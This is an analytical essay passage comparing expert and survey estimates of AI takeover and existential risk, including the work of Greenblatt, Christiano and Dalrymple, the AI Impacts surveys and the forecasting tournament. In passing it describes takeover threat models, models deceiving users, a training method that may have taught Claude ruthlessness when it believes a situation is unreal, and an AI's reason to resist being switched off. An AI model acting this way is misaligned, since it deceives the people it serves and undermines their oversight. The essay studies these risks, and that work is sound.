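| **Overall takeover risk** | | **24%** | **50%** |

The gloomy forecaster's total is about twice the hopeful one's, even though they agree on how dangerous AI is at each level of safety effort. They disagree only about politics, so no discovery about AI alone would resolve the difference.

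Greenblatt concludes that people should mainly work on Plans C and D, and that the staff and leaders of AI companies therefore matter a lot. The table shows how someone could reach that conclusion. For the gloomy forecaster, removing all the risk from Plan A would lower the total risk by only 0.14 percentage points, because Plan A is so unlikely. Cutting the risk under Plan D from 50% to 40% would lower it by 4 points. Political work could help nearly as much, since shifting 10 points of probability from Plan D to Plan B would lower the total risk by 3.5 points.

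A rough roadmap for Plan C, based on the ideas of Greenblatt and a colleague, describes what a company would do with a lead of a few months. It would keep improving its AIs until they were capable enough to do the safety research and manage the project, and then pause. Weaker AIs would be doing the research if it paused earlier, and people might no longer be able to control the AIs if it paused later. During the pause, the company would use most of its lead to make these AIs trustworthy, and then hand over to them. Even so, the roadmap calls a takeover by misaligned AI arguably the most likely outcome, though not necessarily more than 50% likely. It also says that companies will probably do something much less reasonable, so an estimate of the risk under Plan C is not a forecast, even for a company that has a lead.

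Other people doubt that effort makes as much difference as Greenblatt thinks. In an online discussion, one participant observed that supporters of a slow, controlled transition usually expect things to go fairly well if humanity makes a reasonable attempt, while sceptics expect things to go badly by default. Another suggested comparing the chance of success each person would give for every amount of lead time spent on safety. Two people might both give a 30% chance with a month of lead time, but with ten years one might give 90% and the other 40%. They would give similar answers in a survey about the most likely future, but would disagree widely in a debate about an international treaty.

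### What would "no effort" mean?

In 2023, Christiano put the risk of takeover by AI systems that humans build at 15%, given the efforts he realistically expected, and at about 50% if people made no effort to avoid takeover. If they went on making no effort indefinitely, he thought an eventual takeover was 80–90% likely, provided that nothing else went wrong first. If effort never causes a takeover, the first two numbers imply that realistic efforts prevent about 70% of the takeovers that would otherwise happen.

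He warned that "no effort" didn't seem fully coherent, and that the numbers depended heavily on what it meant. Companies want products that do what customers ask, so they would do some alignment work even if they never thought about AI takeover. In his version of the condition, developers also sell AI to police forces and armies, which use it to enforce the law and win wars. He excluded new laws against AI, but found it hard to separate regulation from voluntary measures. It is hard to imagine a world with literally no effort, because people would have to watch AIs lie and steal and do nothing about it.

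"No effort" also doesn't mean "no alignment researchers". When asked how much more worried he would be if they all left the field, Christiano replied that his predictions had little to do with any alignment research then under way. His uncertainty was mostly about how hard the problem would be.

The commenter who had prompted these estimates gave a probability above 95% for extinction, takeover or disempowerment if governance failed. The commenter later explained that governance failing meant that whatever people try turns out to be insufficient, not that they make no effort, so the estimate doesn't necessarily contradict Christiano's 50%. That condition almost guarantees a very high number, because if the measures are insufficient, only luck can prevent a disaster. Someone who considers alignment easy could accept the 95% and still think insufficient measures are unlikely.

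Christiano thought some real disagreement remained, because the commenter was confident that takeover would be a hard problem and he wasn't. He suggested that people who shared that confidence might double his takeover probabilities, which would raise the 15% to 30%. The doubling makes sense if he saw about a 50% chance that the problem was real and hard, and little risk otherwise, since 0.5 × 30% is 15%.

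### Dalrymple's revised estimate

Dalrymple's optimism is surprising because he ran a programme at the Advanced Research and Invention Agency that treated powerful AI as untrustworthy. The plan was to keep such an AI in a sealed environment and use only outputs that came with a proof that they met their specification.

In two online dialogues in January 2026, Dalrymple explained why he had changed his mind. In *Is there a Natural Abstraction of Good?*, by Alfour and davidad (Dalrymple's online name), he says that systems like AlphaZero, which mastered board games without studying human play, had persuaded him that an AI could become a brilliant strategist without any moral understanding. Language models changed his mind back. He now thinks that the most efficient way to build a capable AI in practice involves teaching it nearly all human concepts, including moral ones, and that this makes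 alignment much easier than he had expected.

In *LLM Alignment, ethical and mathematical realism, and the most important actions*, by Vals and davidad, he says that models are probably "in the right basin". He expects models that start with roughly good values to end up with better ones as they reflect and improve themselves, just as a marble released anywhere inside a bowl rolls to the bottom. He agrees that today's models often try to deceive their users, and he still called a risk of 5–8% unacceptable.

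The condition that Transformer reported, "no further progress on alignment", most plausibly means that human researchers find no better methods while AIs go on improving themselves. If it meant that models never became better aligned, it would rule out the process that Dalrymple is counting on. Someone who doesn't believe in the basin could give a far higher risk under the same condition.

Many people disagree with Dalrymple. Gabriel Alfour, his opponent in the first dialogue, thinks that neither people nor models have discovered a general concept of goodness, and that our moral judgement fails badly outside familiar situations. He says that models regularly lie to him and give contradictory moral answers depending on how he asks. In *Ivan Vendrov's Shortform*, Vendrov says that thousands of hours of conversation with the models seem to be most of what persuaded Dalrymple. He argues that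 either Dalrymple is right and the technical problem is basically solved, or the models have fooled one of the people who best understand the danger. Conversation is weak evidence, because a model that had only learned to sound wise would make the same impression. Dalrymple himself says that existing benchmarks don't measure this kind of goodness well and that he can't pass his evidence on to others.

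By mid-2026 he had lowered his estimate again, to less than 5%. In The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast interview, he divides it into five dangers of about one percentage point each:

- He is wrong that AIs tend towards wisdom.
- Solar farms crowd out the land that people need to grow food.
- Somebody uses AI to make a catastrophic biological weapon.
- A country attacks with a military AI, wrongly believing that it has a decisive advantage.
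- Two powerful coalitions with mostly good values go to war with each other.

Only the first of these is a failure of alignment, so he is implicitly about 99% confident that an alignment failure won't destroy us. But he gives a 20–30% chance to a "somewhat dystopian" concentration of power that falls short of catastrophe.

When the interviewer asked how much further the risk could fall, Dalrymple's answer depended on the level of effort. He said the chance of a misaligned AI would be zero if developers knew and used every ordinary alignment method that works. If humanity were better coordinated, he would have it pause for about 12 years, collect enough of those methods to reduce the risk to about 2%, and then go ahead. (The 2% presumably covers all five dangers, since misalignment accounts for only about one percentage point before any pause.) But he thinks a slowdown is so unlikely politically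 that the question hardly matters, which leaves the risk at just under 5%.

In January he had called this an exceptionally dangerous time to pause, because openly available AI was already close to very dangerous abilities and the world needed aligned AI to defend itself. That is compatible with wanting a 12-year pause if everybody observes it. "More safety effort" can therefore lower the risk in one estimate and raise it in another, depending on who takes part.

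### Comparing estimates with different conditions

Christiano's 2023 list gives all-things-considered estimates, which allow for everything he expected people to do about the risk. An estimate that assumes no further progress can't be compared directly with these. Suppose Ana reports a 20% risk if alignment research stops, but she expects it to continue and puts the risk at 5% in that case. Ben reports 10%, all things considered. A list of the published numbers would show Ana's estimate as twice Ben's, although the risk she expects is half of what he expects.

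Without Ana's second number, we could still say that her all-things-considered risk is probably no higher than 20%, because safety research usually helps. But it can backfire, as Dalrymple thinks one of Anthropic's training methods did. During some of Claude's training, the company tells it that it is in a test and that breaking the rules is useful, so that cheating there doesn't make its character worse. Dalrymple thinks Claude has instead learned to be ruthless whenever it believes a situation isn't real.

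Different assumptions about safety effort may also explain part of the change in Dalrymple's estimates in 2026. His 5–8% assumed no further progress on alignment, but when he told The Cognitive Revolution that his P(doom) was under 5%, he didn't mention that assumption. He could have lowered his estimate without changing any of his views, by including the research he expects people to do.

The gap between Dalrymple's estimate and Christiano's depends on how much safety effort Christiano's assumes. Christiano's overall probability that most people die in a takeover was 11%, about 1.4 to 2.2 times Dalrymple's 5–8%. With no effort to avoid takeover, Christiano's probability of takeover rises to 50%. If half of those takeovers kill most people, as in his main estimate, the probability of mass death is about 25%, or three to five times Dalrymple's. This comparison is fairer but still rough, because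 Christiano's condition would stop people from using even existing safety methods, while Dalrymple's would only stop them from finding new ones.

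## How much disagreement remains when the question is the same

Allowing for different assumptions, as in the comparison of Dalrymple with Christiano, narrows some gaps between estimates but not others. Two estimates are compatible if one person could consistently hold both. To check this, we list outcomes that exclude each other and cover every possibility, then see whether we can give them probabilities that add up to 100% and match both estimates.

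An estimate *p* for event A and an estimate *q* for event B are incompatible only in these cases:

- A can't happen without B, but *p* is higher than *q*.
- A and B can't both happen, but *p* + *q* is more than 1.
- At least one of A and B must happen, but *p* + *q* is less than 1.

If the events have no such link, one person can consistently assign any probability *p* to A and any probability *q* to B. For example, they could treat A and B as independent and assign *pq* to both happening, *p*(1 − *q*) to A alone, (1 − *p*)*q* to B alone, and the rest to neither.

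The test is easy to pass, so compatible estimates don't show that two people agree. Suppose Carla puts the chance of an AI takeover at 5%, and Dan puts the chance of humanity wasting most of its potential at 60%. One person could believe both, but Dan might put the chance of a takeover at 55%. A failed test is more informative, because it means that the two people disagree, or that at least one of them has misread the question or given an answer that doesn't fit their other beliefs.

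### One forecaster, five success rates

An invented forecaster has the following beliefs about AI. Each row of the table adds a requirement to the rows above it.

| Requirement | Chance that it holds, if all the earlier ones do | Chance that everything so far holds |
|---|---|---|
| The leading lab's AI is intent-aligned | 90% | 90% |
| No AI from any developer takes over | 85% | 77% |
| No group of people seizes power, and nothing else ruins the future | 80% | 61% |
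| All this is still true in 2100 | 85% | 52% |
| The future comes close to its potential | 50% | 26% |

She could tell one interviewer that success has a 90% chance and another that it has a 26% chance without changing her mind. If a list of expert opinions included both answers under different names, readers would think an optimist and a pessimist disagreed by 64 percentage points.

The 77% leaves out futures in which the leading lab fails but somebody contains its AI. Those futures could add as much as 10 points, so her probability that no AI takes over is between 77% and 87%.

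Suppose a colleague reports a 60% chance of success and means the last row. He must then give at least 60% to every row above it. His 60% is lower than her 90% and compatible with it, but he gives the future more than twice the chance she does of coming close to its potential. We can only discover this by asking both of them about the same row.

### Two surveys that definitions can't reconcile

In May 2021 Rob Bensinger, who worked at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the organisation Yudkowsky co-founded, sent a survey to about 117 people working on long-term AI risk. *“Existential risk from AI” survey results* gives the answers of the 44 who replied. Bensinger asked how likely it was that the overall value of the future would be "drastically less than it could have been" as a result of:

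1. "humanity not doing enough technical AI safety research"
2. "AI systems not doing/optimizing what the people deploying them wanted/intended"

According to a note, the question about research compared our future with that of a world that made an enormous effort, such as having ten thousand top researchers work together for 200 years before anyone built artificial general intelligence. The median answers were 20% for too little research and 30% for AI not doing what its deployers intended, and the means were about 30% and 40%.

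The same year, Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked 75 researchers for the probability of an existential catastrophe due to AI at any time. The survey used Bostrom's definition of existential catastrophe and counted any that humanity could have avoided by developing, deploying or governing AI differently. That includes misuse, catastrophes to which AI only contributed, and futures in which people survive but use AI so badly that they fall permanently and drastically short of their potential. The median answer was 10% and the mean was 23%.

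A future ruined by AI that didn't do what its deployers intended should nearly always count as an existential catastrophe due to AI, but many existential catastrophes due to AI involve systems that did exactly what their deployers intended. The event in the second survey is therefore broader, and one of the people who ran that survey said its results should have been higher than Bensinger's. If everyone in a group gives the broader event at least as high a probability as the narrower one, the group's median for the broader event must be at least as high, but the second survey's median was a third of Bensinger's.

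So the estimates of 30% and 10% fail the compatibility test. Different definitions can't fully explain the gap and, if anything, make it harder to explain. Bensinger and the other survey's organisers discussed several other explanations.

#### Who answered

The most obvious is that the surveys reached different people. MIRI staff made up 5 of the 27 respondents who told Bensinger where they worked, but only 1 of the 43 who told Clarke, Carlier and Schuett. They were also far more worried than anyone else about AI not doing what its deployers intended:

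| Bensinger's respondents | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI | 70% | 80% |
| No employer given | 35% | 45% |
| OpenAI | 26% | 21% |
| All employers other than MIRI combined | 26% | 28% |

This helps less than we might expect. Leaving out the five known MIRI respondents lowers the overall mean only from 40% to about 35%. Even the 22 people who named another employer had a median of 26%, more than twice the 10% in the other survey. (Some of the 17 who named no employer may also have worked at MIRI.)

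The two surveys also differed in whom they asked. Both went to MIRI, Open Philanthropy, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Bensinger also approached OpenAI and DeepMind, and wanted anyone who researched long-term AI topics, which could include engineers who had thought little about forecasting. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett added a range of smaller groups and policy organisations, and asked only for people who had taken time to form their own views about existential risk from AI.

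Even someone inside the field can misjudge what colleagues believe. In 2017, Bensinger predicted that at least 80% of safety researchers at five leading organisations would assign a probability above 10% to a claim much like the one about too little research. In the survey, 11 of the 19 technical and strategy researchers at those organisations (58%) did so. Bensinger thought the field had probably changed since 2017, but also that the prediction should have been more cautious.

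#### How the surveys asked

Bensinger left a blank for people to fill in with a probability. Clarke, Carlier and Schuett offered a list of options from 0.0001% to 100%, with fourteen below 10% and only two above 90%. Bensinger argued that such a list suggests that low answers are normal. The low options also came first, and Bensinger had to scroll a lot to see the higher ones, but doubted that the order mattered much.

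Respondents may also have reacted to the person asking. Some had probably followed an online argument in which Bensinger criticised a low estimate of AI risk, and many probably knew that Bensinger considered the risk high. An organiser of the other survey suggested that "existential catastrophe" sounds less likely than a future that is drastically worse than it could have been, even though the two phrases are meant to describe nearly the same thing. Some people may also have read "existential catastrophe" as "extinction", despite being given a definition.

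A reader who collected such estimates found that Bensinger's results were about the fourth highest of roughly 15. One possible reason is that people give lower estimates in public to avoid sounding like cranks. A researcher in the discussion had noticed themselves giving unusually low probabilities to people who might be put off by high ones. If that were the main cause, anonymous surveys should generally produce higher numbers than public statements, but three earlier anonymous surveys all came out well below Bensinger's.

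The organiser thought several of these causes had probably combined with chance, which can matter a good deal with 44 respondents. Neither survey randomly gave similar people different versions of its question, so we can't tell how much each cause contributed.

### When researchers get different wordings at random

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has repeatedly surveyed people who publish at leading AI conferences and journals, as its *FAQ* describes. Its *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* reports the latest edition, from 2024, which had 1,580 respondents. The comparison here comes from the 2023 edition, which had 2,778 respondents and used nearly the same questions as other years.

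Each person received one of three questions, chosen at random, about the probability of "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The questions differed only in the cause and the deadline:

| Cause | Deadline | Median in 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances | None | 5% |
| Future AI advances | Within the next 100 years | 5% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI systems | None | 10% |

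Losing control of advanced AI is one way AI advances could cause extinction, so the question about control describes a narrower event. Its median answer should be no higher than the broader question's 5%, but it was 10%. Respondents were randomly assigned to the questions, so differences between the two groups, other than those due to chance, can't explain the gap.

The answers differ less than the doubling of the median suggests. People like round numbers, so many answers are exactly 5% or 10%, and the median can jump from one to the other when a fairly small share of people change their answers. Depending on the wording of the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave a probability of at least 10%, and the median reaches 10% once that share passes one half.

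The difference may arise because people find an outcome easier to imagine when the question explains how it could happen. They may also think of causes that a general question would not bring to mind. Bensinger's question also named a cause, while Clarke, Carlier and Schuett asked about AI in general, so the same effect may have widened the gap between their surveys.

Wording makes an even bigger difference to forecasts of when AI will arrive. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but didn't give a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable until 2116. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists this 69-year gap among the known problems with expert surveys. An occupation is a collection of tasks, so a machine that can do every task should be able to do every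 job. A calculation of risk by 2100 will give very different results depending on which date it uses.

A set of beliefs can make two seemingly contradictory answers compatible even if no respondent held those beliefs. A commenter on *AI Impacts Survey December 2023 Edition* suggested that two sets of answers would be consistent if some people thought severe disempowerment was good. After reading the full questions, the commenter realised that part of the difference came from the 100-year deadline, but found it far-fetched that much of the risk lay beyond it. Both explanations are coherent, but no set of beliefs can make an outcome more likely than a broader outcome that includes it.

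AI Impacts draws the more modest conclusion that the median researcher in the survey sees at least a 5% chance of extinction or something similarly bad. This holds for every wording of the question, including a separate question about "extremely bad" outcomes. The result doesn't seem to depend on worried people being more willing to take part, since respondents who had thought little or very little about the effects of smarter-than-human machines also had a median of 5%.

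### Answers to identical questions

The February 2026 survey of summit attendees gave all 59 respondents the same question, about human extinction or permanent human disempowerment before 2100. Their answers ranged from 5% to 95%. The median was 25%, the mean was 34%, and the middle half of the answers ran from 14% to 50%. Nine people answered 70% or more.

Differences in when respondents expected powerful AI to arrive explain little of their disagreement about risk. They each gave the year by which they expected a 50% chance of AI able to automate more than 90% of the jobs in the 2025 economy. Every answer fell between 2027 and 2045, leaving at least 55 years before the shared deadline. People with earlier dates tended to give higher risk estimates, but the correlation was only −0.25, so a straight-line relationship with the dates accounts for about 6% of the variation in those estimates.

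The respondents also had much in common. The organisers warned that the sample probably leaned towards people who already thought existential risk was worth working on, and critics said that it came largely from one intellectual circle and left out many others who think about AI safety. A survey with more sceptics would presumably have found a wider range of answers.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 contest, did include them. Its participants included 88 superforecasters and 29 AI experts. They read background material, including earlier expert estimates where any existed, and had the chance to debate before giving their final answers. Everyone estimated the probability of human extinction from AI by the same dates:

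| Deadline | Superforecasters' median | AI experts' median |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The AI experts' median is 200 times the superforecasters' for 2030 but only about 8 times theirs for 2100. In percentage points, the gap grows from almost nothing to about 2.6. So whether the groups are closer together for the later deadline depends on whether we compare their medians by ratio or by difference.

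People within each group disagreed even more. Apart from two outliers, the AI experts' estimates for 2100 ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty. The highest superforecaster estimate was about 100 billion times the lowest nonzero one. Among superforecasters and specialists combined, again excluding zeros, one in twenty gave an estimate below about one in a million, and one in twenty gave an estimate above 37%.

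Most of the factor of 100 billion comes from differences among people who all think extinction is extremely unlikely. Nobody has made enough one-in-a-billion forecasts to know whether theirs are any good, and someone who answers one in a million would probably make much the same decisions as someone who answers one in a trillion. The difference between one in a million and 37% matters far more, because people who give those answers would want very different policies.

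People's estimates of very small probabilities also depend on how they write them down. In a related test, members of the public put the risk of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at a median of 5% when they answered in percentages. When people first saw examples of rare events, such as a 1-in-300,000 chance of dying by lightning, and then answered in the form "1 in X", the median for the same risk was 1 in 30 million, which is 1.5 million times lower.

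If that applied to AI researchers, their answer of 5% could reflect a belief that the risk is tiny. AI Impacts doubts this, because someone who believed the risk was minuscule and felt obliged to give a whole number would more naturally choose 0% or 1%. The theory would also have to explain the many answers of 10% and 50%. People who have thought a lot about the subject give similar or slightly higher numbers. AI Impacts also knows of only one study that has found such a large effect, and it is unclear which of the two formats better reflects what people believe.

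Surveys that ask nearly the same question can still be hard to compare. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports how the audience at a Harvard event answered, before it began, a question adapted from AI Impacts' general question about extinction or disempowerment. The audience's median answer fell in the 40–60% range and its mean was 50.5%, compared with a median of 5% and a mean of 16.2% among AI researchers. But the audience had chosen to attend an event about AI risk, picked from ranges instead of writing a number, and answered more than two years later, after AI had advanced considerably. The adapted question also included the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to assume that nobody would slow AI down. At most, the roughly tenfold difference in medians shows how far apart two groups' answers can be when the wording is almost the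 same.

### Different readings of the same words

People can read the same question differently and so estimate different events. The best evidence for this is Bensinger's survey, because many respondents explained their answers and some gave the number they would have chosen under another reading.

One respondent gave 50% to AI not doing what its deployers intended, but said that on the most plausible narrow reading the answer was "more like 15%". The higher number included futures in which AI fails to deliver what people want only because nobody ever builds AI advanced enough to create a nearly ideal world. Another gave 56%, taking the question to be about AI doing things that are bad for the future. The literal question was about AI departing from its deployers' wishes, which could be good if those wishes were bad, and the respondent would have given that 38%.

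A third respondent answered 96%, expecting many deployers not to care what their AI did. The respondent counted catastrophes caused by such carelessness as unintended, reasoning that even careless deployers don't expect to die, and would have answered about 85% otherwise.

The question about safety research produced similar problems. One respondent answered 15%, assuming that the ten thousand researchers would hand over a blueprint that AI developers might ignore. The same respondent would have answered about 30% if the researchers built the AI themselves. Another noticed that such a large research effort might also solve cooperation problems and so prevent nuclear war. That respondent gave a 10% chance to a future ruined by too little research, but only 5% to one ruined by AI not doing what its deployers intended.

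Such comments also weaken the claim that the two 2021 surveys are incompatible. The rule about broader events applies only if respondents understood the events as written. The respondent who counted futures without advanced AI included outcomes that Clarke, Carlier and Schuett might not have called a catastrophe due to AI. A few such readings wouldn't change a median of 44 answers much, but nobody knows how many other respondents read the question in similar ways without saying so.

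"Drastically" is also ambiguous. One reader couldn't tell whether Bensinger meant a large fraction of the future's possible value or a large amount. Losing 0.1% of the reachable universe, for example, would be a small fractional loss but would still mean losing a vast number of stars. Bensinger had meant a large fraction, and pointed out that no respondent had reported being confused, but admitted that people could misread the question without noticing. Bensinger also thought that losing 10% of all reachable galaxies would clearly be an existential catastrophe, whereas the forum commenter who discussed Nesov's argument suggested that the loss would have to exceed 99.999%. If both expected humanity to keep half of the galaxies, they would be predicting the same future, but only Bensinger would call it an existential catastrophe.

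AI Impacts acknowledges that its questions don't separate extinction from severe disempowerment. It suspects that extinction accounts for a small part of the answers, partly because some respondents wrote about other dangers in their comments. Yet nearly all the headlines in January 2024 gave a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity, according to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*.

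In the February 2026 survey, a respondent's answer could depend heavily on how they read "disempowerment". The invented respondent could answer either 20% or 50%, a gap almost as wide as the one between the 25th and 75th percentiles of the real answers. The question also didn't mention AI. One respondent wrote that most of their probability came from the indirect effects of new technology, such as a nuclear war after civilisation collapses, so their answer can't be read as a probability of losing control of AI.

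Different readings of the question could in theory reconcile 5% with 95%, but only for people who are nearly certain of a friendly handover of power to AIs, and it is hard to believe that many people at either end of the range are. Such a person might give 5% to extinction or a hostile takeover, 90% to people permanently handing power to AIs that keep human values, and 5% to people staying in charge. They would answer 5% if they didn't count the handover as disempowerment and 95% if they did.

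Other disagreements are too large to be explained by any known difference in how people read the question. One of Bensinger's respondents gave 2% to AI not doing what its deployers intended, and added that this wasn't because they doubted people would achieve artificial general intelligence, which they thought was about 94% likely. The respondent who answered 96% would still have said 85% on the more lenient reading. Both work on long-term AI risk, and their answers would still be 83 percentage points apart.

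Tighter definitions haven't produced agreement either. "Human extinction by 2100" is much clearer than "disempowerment", but the tournament's answers still ranged from around one in a million to more than one in three. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* defined catastrophe even more precisely, and its sceptics and concerned forecasters still disagreed widely at the end.

Part of the remaining spread may come from how much people adjust their estimates towards each other's. A reader of Bensinger's results suggested asking each person for two estimates, one based only on their own reasoning and one that also accounts for what others believe, and predicted that the second estimates would be closer together. If so, two people whose arguments hadn't changed could look far apart in one survey and fairly close in another, depending on which estimate they chose to report.

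### What the experts disagree about

A probability doesn't show which facts people disagree about, so Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, asked 111 AI experts how strongly they agreed with nine statements instead. About two thirds were academics, 16% worked in industry and 9% were AI safety researchers. The scale ran from 1 for strong disagreement to 5 for strong agreement. The average answers to four of the statements were:

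| Statement | Safety researchers | Academics | Industry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing machine learning methods can produce artificial general intelligence | 3.57 | 2.40 | 2.29 |
| Future AIs will be tools without their own goals | 2.57 | 3.09 | 3.50 |
| People can always turn off AIs that behave badly | 1.29 | 2.93 | 2.71 |
| Catastrophic risks from AI are overstated | 1.57 | 3.27 | 3.57 |

Respondents who expected AIs to be tools were more likely to think that we can switch them off and that others exaggerate the risks. Field describes two worldviews, one in which AI is a controllable tool and one in which it is an uncontrollable agent. Two people who agree on every definition of doom could still disagree on factual questions, such as whether an advanced AI will have goals of its own and whether people will be able to turn it off.

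Agreement with a general statement about risk can hide disagreement about how likely a catastrophe is. In the survey, 77% agreed that technical AI researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks, and 43% agreed that such risks are overstated. If the same people answered both, at least 20% must have agreed with both. Someone can take a risk seriously and still think others exaggerate it, so agreement with the first statement is compatible with assigning almost any probability above zero to a catastrophe.

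Field suggests that scepticism may come more from not knowing the arguments than from rejecting them. Among respondents, 63% had never heard of instrumental convergence or had heard only the name. It is the idea behind Yudkowsky's point that almost any goal gives an AI a reason to stay switched on. Of those who knew about scalable oversight, meaning ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors, 15% thought we could always turn a badly behaved AI off, compared with 41% of the others.

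The evidence for this explanation is fairly weak. The correlation between knowing about instrumental convergence and thinking the risks overstated was only −0.23, which corresponds to about 5% of the variation. The causation could also run the other way, because people who are already worried have more reason to study the subject. Only about 10% of the people Field emailed replied, and at most about ten of the survey's respondents were safety researchers, most of them from a single fellowship programme.

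Field also gave each participant a short text to read, chosen at random from four. Three were warnings about dangerous technology, including an argument by Stuart Russell about alignment, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about preventing the misuse of AI. People became slightly more worried on average, but the change was too small to rule out chance. A few minutes of reading is a poor substitute for knowing the subject, so this doesn't refute Field's explanation. That explanation is harder to reconcile with the sceptics in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, who studied and debated the subject for weeks and still barely changed their estimates.
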